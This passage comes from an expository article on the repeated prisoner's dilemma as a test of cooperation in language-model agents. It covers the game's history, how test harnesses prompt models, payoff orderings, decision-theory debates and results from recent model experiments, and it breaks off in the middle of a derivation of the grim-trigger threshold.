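# The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as a Test of Cooperation in Language-Model Agents

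## The game and how it is put to a language model

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate. In the repeated (or "iterated") prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play multiple rounds and can see what happened in earlier ones, so a player can respond to a defection by defecting in a later round. Social scientists and biologists have long used the repeated game to study when self-interested players cooperate. More recently, researchers have given it to large language models to see whether they cooperate, retaliate, forgive and take future rounds into account.

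Suppose two delivery firms work in the same city, and each has a software agent that sends the other firm a report on road closures every morning. Compiling a fresh report takes work, but an agent can copy yesterday's with no effort. If both agents send fresh reports, each firm gains 3 points that day, and if both send stale ones, each gains 1. If one agent sends a stale report and receives a fresh one, its firm gains 5 points and the other firm, which did the work and got little back, gains 0. Neither agent sees the other's report before sending its own.

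Sending the fresh report is cooperation and sending the stale one is defection. Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters:

- T, the temptation: I defect and you cooperate (5 in the story).
- R, the reward: we both cooperate (3).
- P, the punishment: we both defect (1).
- S, the sucker's payoff: I cooperate and you defect (0).

Payoffs in that order, from T down to S, make a prisoner's dilemma. If the firms swapped reports only once, each agent would do better by sending a stale one. But they will swap again tomorrow, and an agent that cheats today may get a stale report in return.

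### From RAND to Axelrod's tournaments

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first experiment with the game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They wanted a hard test of the Nash equilibrium, then a new idea, which holds that players will settle on a pair of strategies from which neither gains by changing alone. Their two subjects, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, played 100 rounds for pennies. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the original payoffs, which differed between the players: T, R, P and S were 1, ½, 0 and −1 for one and 2, 1, ½ and −1 for the other. The equilibrium prediction was defection in all 100 rounds, which would have earned the first player nothing and the second 50 cents. Cooperation in every round would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They made 40 cents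 and 65 cents, between the two outcomes, and Roth notes that later experimenters have found the same pattern many times. According to a second-hand story by the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), Williams tried cooperating first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

Dresher and Flood read the result as evidence against equilibrium theory. John Nash, whose theory it was, disagreed in a comment that Roth reproduces. He argued that the subjects had played "one large multimove game" rather than 100 separate ones, so a strategy had to include reactions to what the other player had done. He then described a pair of strategies in which each player cooperates until the other defects, and then always defects. He wrote that this pair is very nearly an equilibrium when there are exactly 100 rounds, and is one when the stopping point is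 indeterminate. He thought 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason backwards from the last, and expected people to play roughly as if the end were open, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". He was also surprised by how poorly the two players had done, writing, "One would have thought them more rational." Dresher and Flood printed the comment but kept their own interpretation. The game got its name later the same year, when the mathematician Albert Tucker saw it on Dresher's blackboard and made up a story about two suspects, each tempted to confess.

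The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited entries, mainly from experts in game theory, for a tournament in which computer programs played the game (*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1980). *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports that each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and that the average payoff over all matches decided the ranking. Tit-for-tat, a very short program from the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

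Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran the contest again with 62 entrants who could study the first set of results. He replaced the fixed match length with five different lengths that the players did not know, so no program could plan a defection for the last round. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to several properties, including that it never defects first and that it answers a defection promptly.

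However, tit-for-tat is not the best strategy in general. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* reports a far larger tournament that included every strategy the researchers could obtain. Tit-for-tat did not win, and the highest-placed entry from Axelrod's second contest came 16th. Almost all of the top fifteen had been produced by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program according to the payoffs it earns. How well a strategy does depends on which others are playing, and this is as true for language models as for tit-for-tat.

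Four simple strategies recur in the experiments on language models, usually as fixed opponents or as yardsticks for describing what a model did:

| Strategy | First move | Later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate, whatever happens |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect, whatever happens |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Copy the other player's last move |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever |

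Grim trigger, the strategy in Nash's comment, plays the same way as tit-for-tat until the other player defects. After that, tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating as soon as the other player does, while grim trigger defects for the rest of the game.

### How a model plays

A language model produces text in response to a text input, called a prompt, and keeps no record of one request when the next arrives. A model in round 7 therefore has no access to rounds 1 to 6 unless the prompt includes them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent of this kind as a model plus a "harness", ordinary computer code that builds the prompts, processes the answers and tracks the state of play. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the harness enforces the rules, keeps score and supplies the model's only record of earlier rounds.

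In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2022 and 2023, the strongest of them OpenAI's GPT-4, on many two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Their procedure shows the parts of such a test clearly. A match runs as follows.

1. The harness turns the payoff table into sentences, one for each of the four possible outcomes, of the form "if you choose this and the other player chooses that, you win so many points and the other player wins so many". The moves have the neutral names Option J and Option F. The text also states that the game will last ten rounds with the same player.
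2. Below the rules the harness adds the history: for each finished round, what both players chose and what both won. In round 1 this part is empty.
3. The prompt closes with the number of the current round and a question asking which option the model chooses.
4. The harness reads off the answer. Akata and colleagues asked for a single token (a word or piece of a word) and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "J" and "F". The likelier one counted as the move. They also set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters a model's output, to zero.
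5. The other player gets its own prompt, written from its own side of the table, and answers without seeing the first player's move. The harness then adds both moves and both scores to both histories and goes back to step 3 for the next round.

The model itself does not change between rounds. If it retaliates in round 5, that is because the text it received in that round contains a defection.

A prompt for the delivery story's payoffs, with K for cooperation and M for defection, might read like this:

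> You are playing a game with one other player. In each round you both pick K or M at the same time. If you both pick K, you get 3 points each. If you both pick M, you get 1 point each. If one of you picks M and the other picks K, the one who picked M gets 5 points and the one who picked K gets 0. After every round there is an 80% chance of another round. Try to collect as many points as you can. Rounds so far: none. This is round 1. Answer with one letter, K or M.

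Let the opponent be a program that plays tit-for-tat, and suppose, purely for illustration, that the model answers K, then M, then K.

| Round | Model | Tit-for-tat | Points (model, program) | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | K | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | M | K | 5, 0 | 8, 3 |
| 3 | K | M | 0, 5 | 8, 8 |

Before round 2, the harness replaces "none" with a line such as "Round 1: you picked K, the other player picked K; you got 3 points, the other player got 3." Before round 3, it adds a second line recording the model's defection and the 5 points it earned. In round 3, the program copies that defection while the model returns to K and gets 0 points. Each player now has 8 points, one fewer than three rounds of mutual cooperation would have given them.

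Grim trigger would have played the same moves as tit-for-tat in these three rounds. The two would first differ in round 4, when tit-for-tat would return to K and grim trigger would stay with M. The model's history is therefore not enough to identify which of them it faces, and an experimenter who sees only a player's moves has the same difficulty identifying that player's strategy.

### What the experimenter has to decide

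The sample prompt contains several decisions that a reader could easily miss. Anyone who runs such an experiment has to settle:

- the payoffs;
- the labels for the moves;
- the ending rule;
- the opponent;
- how much of the history to show;
- what goal to state, if any;
- whether the model may reason in writing, or exchange messages with the other player, before it moves.

Two studies of "the repeated prisoner's dilemma" can differ on nearly all of these. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares repetition with other arrangements that might sustain cooperation, such as contracts, and its set-up contrasts with the older one.

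| Decision | Akata and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | 10, 8, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Ending rule | Ten rounds, announced | 80% chance of another round after each |
| Opponents | Five models, three fixed programs, human participants | Six models in every pairing |
| History shown | All earlier rounds | The last three rounds |
| Stated goal | None in the main runs | Maximise your own total points |
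| Written reasoning | None, a single token | Yes, for all but one model |

Nash saw that a rational player should act differently when the game has no known last round, and Axelrod changed his second tournament accordingly. Akata and colleagues announced the last round, which they point out makes constant defection the equilibrium. In their ten-round games, GPT-4 typically stopped cooperating for good after the other player defected once. This is harder to call a fault than it would be in an open-ended game. Tewolde and colleagues used a continuation probability, the chance after each round that another follows, because rational cooperation depends on the players not knowing when the game will end.

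Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, but trusting a stranger risks a larger loss, relative to the possible gain, in Akata and colleagues' game than in Tewolde and colleagues'. In Akata and colleagues' game, a player that cooperates while the other defects gets 5 points less than if it had also defected, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points more per round than mutual defection. In Tewolde and colleagues' game, both differences are 1 point.

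Experimenters can give people a stake in the game by paying them according to their choices. Dresher and Flood paid their subjects, if only in pennies, and Roth describes how economists came to insist on such payment because they worried that answers to hypothetical questions show little about what people would really do. A language model takes no money home, and its points are numbers in a text, so it matters whether the prompt states a goal. If the prompt gives no goal, the experiment shows what the model does with an unexplained scoring system, which might include treating the other player's points as worth having. If the prompt tells the model to maximise its own points, as Tewolde and colleagues' did, the game is closer to the one in the theory, but the result shows how well the model pursues a selfish goal, not whether it would have adopted one. Either version can be the right one to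 run, depending on what the experimenter wants to measure.

Labels and cover stories are part of the framing, the wording that can change without altering the payoffs. Akata and colleagues called the moves J and F so that their names would not influence the model's choice. They then varied the letters, the order of the options and the unit (points, dollars or coins), and tried cover stories and explicit goals, to check that GPT-4's reluctance to forgive did not depend on a particular wording.

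If the prompt shows only the last three rounds, a model in round 5 can no longer see the first round. If both sides are defecting by then, it may not be able to tell who started it. A model limited to a one-token answer must choose its move immediately, whereas a model that writes first can work through the consequences of each move. Researchers can also study the written text alongside the moves, but the answer is longer and the harness must extract the move from it correctly.

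### Why researchers use this game

The game appeals to researchers partly because it is small. The rules fit in a paragraph, a move is one letter, and a test harness can run thousands of matches without supervision. Researchers can also use more than seventy years of theory to work out what a payoff-maximising player would do under given payoffs and a given ending rule, and compare a model's moves with that.

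People have played the game in laboratories for just as long, so models can also be compared with them. Akata and colleagues added to these human results by having 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4. The players saw rules and a history that matched the model's in content, and they earned a cent for each point.

The practical reason for testing cooperation is that software agents increasingly deal with one another. Tewolde and colleagues point to work on agents for commerce, business decisions and financial trading, where each agent acts for someone whose interests only partly match those of the other side. Yet they found only two multi-agent benchmarks among the hundreds on popular model leaderboards in April 2026, and one of the two was a set of knowledge tests on finance.

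The fame of the prisoner's dilemma is a drawback here because models have been trained on a great deal of writing about it. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did better on it than on three other social dilemmas, and they suspect that this familiarity may be part of the explanation, along with the game's simplicity. A model that plays tit-for-tat in a textbook version of the game may be reproducing a strategy from its training data, and it could behave differently when the same payoffs arise in an exchange of road reports.

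## The payoff ordering and why defection wins a single round

The stage game is the single round that players repeat. If they play it only once, it is a one-shot game. The table below gives the payoffs for both games, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R, R | S, T |
| **Defect** | T, S | P, P |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Because T > R, a player scores more by defecting when the other cooperates, and because P > S, the same is true when the other defects. But because R > P, both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

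### What happens when an inequality fails

The delivery firms' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 form a prisoner's dilemma, but changing one of them can make it a different game. If customers start to avoid a firm that cheats its partner, a stale report sent in exchange for a fresh one might earn 2 points instead of 5. R then exceeds T, and an agent that expects a fresh report does best to send one. If two stale reports on the same morning leave every van in a traffic jam, each firm might score −1 instead of 1. S, which is 0, then exceeds P, and an agent that expects a stale report does better to send a fresh one.

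| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Ordering | Name of the game | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect |
| 2, 3, 1, 0 | R > T > P > S | Stag hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
| 5, 3, −1, 0 | T > R > S > P | Snowdrift, or chicken | Defect | Cooperate |
| 2, 3, −1, 0 | R > T > S > P | Harmony, or prisoner's delight | Cooperate | Cooperate |

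In a stag hunt, the players' problem is trust, since each wants to cooperate if the other will. In snowdrift, each player wants the other to do the work but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. If P exceeds R instead, defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but there is no dilemma because both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave these four games to three models, with 300 runs for each combination of game and cover story. Under most cover stories, GPT-4 cooperated in the stag hunt and harmony, where R exceeds T, and defected in snowdrift and the prisoner's dilemma, where T exceeds R. Whether S exceeds P, which separates snowdrift from the prisoner's dilemma, made little difference. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the result shows the risk of testing a model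 only on the prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter who did so would have seen the correct move and might have concluded that GPT-4 understood the whole payoff table.

### The dominance argument

The case for defecting in a one-shot game takes two lines.

1. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns T and cooperating earns R, and T > R.
2. If the other player defects, defecting earns P and cooperating earns S, and P > S.

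Defecting therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. A player does not have to guess the other's move. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, a player needs to know only its own payoffs, not the other's. The argument also works when the two players have different payoffs, as Dresher and Flood's subjects did.

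Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either can gain T − R by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, that player can gain P − S by switching. If both defect, neither can gain by switching alone. But each then gets P when both could have had R, which in the delivery story means 1 point instead of 3.

The players need not be selfish for this to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of a group can face the same problem whatever their goals, as long as the payoffs measure how well each member's own goal is served. For example, two charities with different missions could be in a prisoner's dilemma.

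### Why taking turns must not pay

In a repeated game, the players can also take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates and the two swapping roles each round. Each player then averages (T + S)/2 per round. Researchers usually want mutual cooperation to be the pair's best outcome, so they add a second condition, 2R > T + S. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player averages 2.5 points per round by taking turns, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

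If T rises to 8, the ordering T > R > P > S still holds and defection still dominates in a single round. But two players who take turns defecting now average 4 points each per round. Two models that coordinated perfectly would therefore cooperate in only half of their moves, and an experimenter who judged them by their cooperation rate would underrate their play.

Not everyone treats this condition as part of the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a slightly weaker form that allows 2R to equal T + S. The entry also shows that if the condition fails in a one-shot game, two players who choose at random, each with the right probability, can do better on average than two who cooperate for certain. If T is 8 and each player cooperates with probability *p*, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 6*p* − 4*p*². This is 3 when *p* is 1 and peaks at 3.25 when *p* is ¾.

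### Comparing payoff tables

Dominance gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. Suppose a player thinks that the other will cooperate with probability *q*. By defecting instead of cooperating, it can expect to gain

*q*(T − R) + (1 − *q*)(P − S).

Both differences are positive, so the gain is positive for every *q*. T − R is what a player makes by exploiting a cooperator, and P − S is what it saves by not being exploited. To compare games with different units, researchers can divide both by R − P, the amount by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection:

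- normalised temptation = (T − R)/(R − P)
- normalised loss = (P − S)/(R − P)

Adding a constant to all four payoffs leaves the differences between them unchanged. Multiplying the payoffs by a positive number multiplies every difference by that number, so the ratios between differences stay the same. A player who maximises expected points ranks its options in the same order after either change. In theory, it makes no difference whether an experimenter pays in cents or dollars, or gives each player 100 extra points a round. The same is true of the repeated game, provided that the players cannot affect the number of rounds.

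Here are four sets of payoffs that researchers have used with models or might use.

| T, R, P, S | 2R > T + S? | Normalised temptation | Normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 6 > 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10, 8, 5, 0 | 16 > 10 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4 > 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 + *x*, 10, *x*, 0 | 20 > 10 + *x* | *x*/(10 − *x*) | *x*/(10 − *x*) |

The first row is the delivery story, the second is Akata and colleagues' game, and the third is Tewolde and colleagues'. All three satisfy both conditions, but they differ in how the temptation compares with the loss. In Akata and colleagues' game, the loss is two and a half times the temptation, so a model has more reason to defect out of caution than out of greed. In the delivery story, the temptation is twice the loss.

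The last row is a family of games from *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026). A player who cooperates gives up *x* points and gives the other player 10, whatever the other player does. Both conditions hold for any *x* between 0 and 10. The normalised temptation and loss are both 1/9 when *x* is 1, and both 9 when *x* is 9. An experimenter can therefore raise *x* to see whether a model cooperates less when it has to give up more points to do so.

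### Are points all that the player cares about?

Critics of the dominance argument accept its arithmetic but dispute its assumptions, starting with the assumption that a player cares only about its own points.

Suppose a player values each of the other player's points at half of one of its own. In the delivery story, T, R, P and S are then worth 5, 4.5, 1.5 and 2.5 to it. S exceeds P, so this player is in a game of snowdrift. In Akata and colleagues' game, the same attitude gives 10, 12, 7.5 and 5, which is a stag hunt. In Tewolde and colleagues' game, it gives 3, 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the player has no reason to prefer either move. Moderate concern for the other player therefore has quite different effects in three games that are all prisoner's dilemmas by their stated payoffs.

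The standard reply is that payoffs, by definition, include everything a player cares about. If a player values the other's points, the numbers in the prompt are not its payoffs, and its cooperation does not count against the theory. Tewolde and colleagues take this view and describe the assumption as fundamental to their games being dilemmas, which is why their prompt specifies a selfish goal.

This reply preserves the theorem, but experimental results remain hard to interpret. A model's goals depend on its training as well as its instructions, and a prompt may not fully override the training. If a model cooperates after being told to maximise its own points, the experimenter cannot tell from that move alone whether it made a mistake or gave some weight to the other player's score.

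A prompt can also push a model too hard toward defection. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on the internal mechanisms behind such choices, uses a prompt that tells the model it is a rational agent and should maximise its own cumulative payoff. The description of the game adds that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium. The paper acknowledges this as a confound, since a model may defect because of this wording.

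### Are the two choices independent?

The dominance argument also holds the other player's move fixed while comparing the two options. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that this is a mistake when the players reason alike.

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single letter, C or D, to serve as their move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. He told them to aim only to maximize their own winnings. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Axelrod, one of the twenty, defected without hesitation because there would be no second round. Some cooperated for reasons other than money. Charles Brenner, for example, did not want an international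 journal to record him as a defector.

Hofstadter had hoped that most players would cooperate. He argued that if pure reasoning settles the question, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who separately divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either all of them will cooperate or all of them will defect, and since each person prefers the first outcome, cooperating is the rational choice. He called players who reason like this, and who rely on each other to do so, superrational. He insisted that the argument involves no telepathy and works even if the others' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes.

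His friend Sidney Nagel, who lost sleep over the decision and then defected, gave the usual reply: "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". D earns more whatever the envelopes contain. Defenders of the dominance argument can add that proving two players will agree does not prove they will agree on C. If the dominance argument is sound, two identical reasoners will both see that it is and defect.

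This is a disagreement about what makes a choice rational. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), which extends Hofstadter's idea to games where the players' positions differ, traces the disagreement to the Nash equilibrium's assumption that the opponent's strategy stays fixed while a player looks for a better strategy of its own. Causal decision theory keeps that assumption because it compares only what each action would cause. Evidential decision theory lets a player treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar player will do, so it can recommend cooperating.

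On the evidential view, it matters how similar the players are. Suppose the other player's move matches mine with probability *m*, whichever move I make. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff if

*m* > (T − S)/[(T − S) + (R − P)].

With Hofstadter's payoffs, *m* must be above 5/7 (about 71%). Two of his friends picked at random would have given the same answer only 56% of the time, so they were probably not alike enough for his argument to work, even for someone who accepts its logic.

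Two copies of a language model are much more alike than two of Hofstadter's friends. If a model plays itself at temperature zero and both copies receive the same text, they will make the same first move, barring small numerical differences between runs. Their histories will then be identical, so they will make the same move in every later round, and neither can exploit the other. At a higher temperature, the copies have the same probability of cooperating, but the harness draws each move separately, so their moves can differ.

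Still, a model can use this fact only if it knows it. Tewolde and colleagues' prompt calls the opponent "another player", which gives a model no reason to think that it faces a copy of itself. Even a model that knew would have to choose between Hofstadter's argument and Nagel's.

The objection is stronger when the players are programs that can read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) allows for this by stating that defection is dominant in a one-shot game if the players are opaque to each other. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and no defector can exploit either of them, but a CliqueBot also defects against a program that does the same thing in a different programming language. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that avoid this weakness by looking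 for a proof of what the opponent will do. Even a causal decision theorist can accept cooperation here, because the text of one program affects the other's move. A model that knows nothing about its opponent is playing the opaque game, where defection is dominant.

### What models do in a single round

Tewolde and colleagues ran the one-shot game as a baseline for their other experiments. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each model played every model, including itself, three times. The moves had neutral labels. Models gave a percentage for each move, and the harness drew the move from those percentages.

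The five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time and so averaged only 0.72 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when both defect. The others averaged between 1.06 and 1.28.

Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o recognised that one action was dominant but still mixed its moves to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in rock-paper-scissors, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. GPT-4o's cooperation also does not seem to be motivated by kindness, since arguments from trust or the common good were almost absent from the models' written reasoning and the few examples came from Gemini.

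Earlier reports had mainly attributed defection to reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues cite two papers from 2025, Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models* and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by reasoning*, which found that models trained to reason at length cooperate less than others. In the new baseline, Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning also defected, although neither is a reasoning model. Gemini is the better evidence because it had to answer without any explanation, whereas the prompt asked Qwen to think step by step. As an explanation, Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told each model to maximise its own points, and it takes very little reasoning to see that defecting earns 3 points instead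 of 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects.

### Does the size of the stakes matter?

In theory, multiplying all the payoffs by ten should change nothing. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They multiplied penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 for T, R, P and S by 0.1, 1 or 10. The normalised temptation is 0.5 and the normalised loss is 1 in all three versions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 games in English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. Each game lasted ten rounds rather than one, and the models were told this. The prompts also gave every player either a cooperative or a selfish personality.

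Every model cooperated more at the two higher stakes than at the lowest, and the combined results showed the same pattern in every language. Claude's cooperation rate, over all rounds and pairings, rose by roughly 25 percentage points, while Mistral's barely changed. Stakes changed cooperation most with French prompts and much less with Arabic ones. Across all models, the share of players that Huynh and colleagues classified as always defecting fell from about 39% at the lowest stakes to about 18% at the highest. The effect is statistically clear but modest compared with the other variation in the data. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their tests treated the two players in a game as independent.

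They contrast this with a model of evolution in which players tend to copy others who earn more. There, higher stakes have the opposite effect, and about 97% of the population always defects when the multiplier is 10. Scaling the payoffs does not change which choice earns more, but it does change how the simulated players copy each other. The chance of copying depends on the difference in payoffs multiplied by a fixed sensitivity, so making the payoffs ten times as large has the same effect as making the players ten times as sensitive. A fully rational player in a game with a known last round would defect at all three scales.

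Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models learned to cooperate at high stakes from their safety training and from human text. But the models may have reacted to how the numbers looked rather than to the stakes, since the lowest multiplier turns penalties of 2 and 6 into 0.2 and 0.6. A second experiment, with three small open-weight models, thirty rounds and multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, does not show which explanation is right. Cooperation was highest at multipliers of 1 and 10, and it levelled off or fell somewhat at 100 and 1,000. It should have kept rising if larger stakes simply made models more cooperative. Whatever the cause, two experiments with the same normalised payoffs may get different cooperation rates only because one uses bigger numbers.

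## How a chance of another round can sustain cooperation

A delivery agent may have reason to send a fresh report today if the other agent would otherwise send it a stale one tomorrow. This depends first on whether both agents know when they will stop exchanging reports.

### A known last round

Suppose the firms have a contract for exactly ten days and both agents know it. They can then reason as follows.

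1. Day 10 has no tomorrow. The agents are in a one-shot game, so both defect, whatever happened on days 1 to 9.
2. On day 9, each agent can work out that both will defect on day 10 anyway. Nothing it does today can change that, so it defects today as well.
3. The same reasoning applies to day 8, then to day 7, and so on back to day 1.

This argument is called backward induction. The agents defect every day and finish with 10 points each, whereas ten days of cooperation would have given them 30 each. A longer contract does not help, because the same argument applies to a thousand days.

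Defecting after every history is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play. Nash equilibrium alone is a weaker requirement and also allows some odd strategies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For example, an agent might plan to defect unless the other agent cooperates on day 5. Against an agent that always defects, this plan produces the same moves as constant defection, because the other agent never cooperates.

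Backward induction requires both players to be rational and to know enough about each other's rationality. On day 9, an agent must know that the other will act rationally on day 10. On day 8, it must also know that the other knows the same about it, and each earlier day adds another layer of knowledge. Game theorists therefore assume common knowledge of rationality: both players are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

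The agents must also keep this knowledge despite evidence against it. After eight days of mutual cooperation, each must still be sure that the other will defect on day 9. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that the assumptions defeat themselves. If a player could cooperate to make its opponent doubt that it is rational, and the opponent then found it worthwhile to cooperate too, a rational player would do better by acting "irrationally".

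*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) restricts each player to choosing a single probability of following grim trigger, which applies after every history. A player therefore cannot plan to cooperate for nine days and defect on the tenth. Raising its chance of defecting at the end also raises its chance of defecting at the start, when it has more to lose. Under this restriction, two players who follow grim trigger for certain can be in equilibrium even with a known last round. With the delivery payoffs, three rounds are enough for this equilibrium. The restriction seems reasonable for an agent that cannot tell one round from another, but less so for a model whose prompt includes both the round number and the length of the game.

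### Slight doubt about the other player

The best-known way to avoid the conclusion of backward induction keeps the number of rounds fixed but drops the assumption of common knowledge. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) supposed that player B assigns a small probability *q* to player A being able to play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise, A is an ordinary payoff-maximiser. In the delivery story, B would suspect that the other firm might have installed a very simple program.

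Suppose that A is in fact an ordinary maximiser. It has a reason to hide this.

1. If A ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, B learns the truth. Backward induction then takes over and both players defect for the rest of the game.
2. A can therefore exploit B's cooperation only once, for 5 points, and gets no more than 1 point in each later round.
3. If A keeps imitating tit-for-tat, B remains in doubt. B then has a reason to cooperate, since a real tit-for-tat player would reward it in every remaining round.
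4. When many rounds remain, A gains more from this continued cooperation than from one successful defection, so it keeps up the imitation.

Kreps and colleagues show that A will certainly play tit-for-tat while more than

(2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q*

rounds remain. Here *a* and *b* are the temptation and the sucker's payoff on a scale where mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. The delivery payoffs give *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.5, so the formula becomes 6/*q* + 2. If B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is a tit-for-tat program, A imitates one until 62 rounds remain. If the chance is 1%, A stops being certain to do so when 602 rounds remain.

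The formula does not include the length of the game. The number of rounds in which either player defects also has an upper limit, regardless of length, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in almost every round. This holds in every equilibrium of the model, although in some of them B may test A with an early defection.

The formula guarantees very little for a short game. In a ten-round game like Akata and colleagues', but with the delivery payoffs, *q* would have to be above 75% to guarantee that A imitates tit-for-tat even in the first round. Cooperation could still be rational at a lower *q*, because the bounds are loose. In an example from Kreps and colleagues, a rational player who is certain the opponent plays tit-for-tat would defect only in the last round, but their bound allows defection in the last ten.

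The doubt can also be about what the other player knows. Suppose B knows that A is an ordinary maximiser, but A is not sure that B knows. A still plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive B, and B pretends to be deceived because B benefits too. Kreps and colleagues extend this to further layers of doubt.

But some kinds of doubt sustain cooperation less reliably than others. In a second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation until near the end is then one of several equilibria, and each player cooperates only if it expects the other to. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect throughout.

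Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that the reputation model predicted people's play well in the laboratory. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect to doubt about the opponent. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible in equilibrium if the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge.

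### An unknown last round

Many experimenters remove the known ending altogether. After each round, the harness makes a random draw, and another round follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. The first round always takes place, the second takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. The expected number of rounds is therefore

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

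If the chance of another round, δ, is 0.8, a game lasts 5 rounds on average. If δ is 0.99, the average is 100 rounds. Individual games vary a lot. When δ is 0.8, one game in five ends after a single round, and about one in ten lasts more than ten rounds.

The chance of another round is δ after every round, so the expected number of further rounds stays the same however long the players have played. Backward induction cannot begin because the players never know that a round is the last.

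A known upper limit on the number of rounds would bring the problem back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper who cannot make more than one sale a second and will not live for a thousand years. He and a customer can be sure they will do business at most 10¹² times, and if that limit is common knowledge, backward induction can start from it. Similarly, a prompt that sets an 80% chance of another round "up to a maximum of 50" describes a finite game. In theory, perfectly rational players would defect from the start, even though a game with δ = 0.8 would almost never reach round 50.

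The continuation probability δ also works as a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it comes one round later. A point in round 4 counts only if the game gets that far, so in round 1 its expected value is δ³ points. An agent facing an 80% chance of another round would therefore value future points the same way as an agent that was certain to play forever but valued each round's points at 80% of the previous round's. Two agents that always cooperate can each expect a total of R/(1 − δ) points, which is 15 with the delivery payoffs and δ = 0.8.

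### The threshold for grim trigger

Suppose the other player uses grim trigger. A player that always cooperates against it expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

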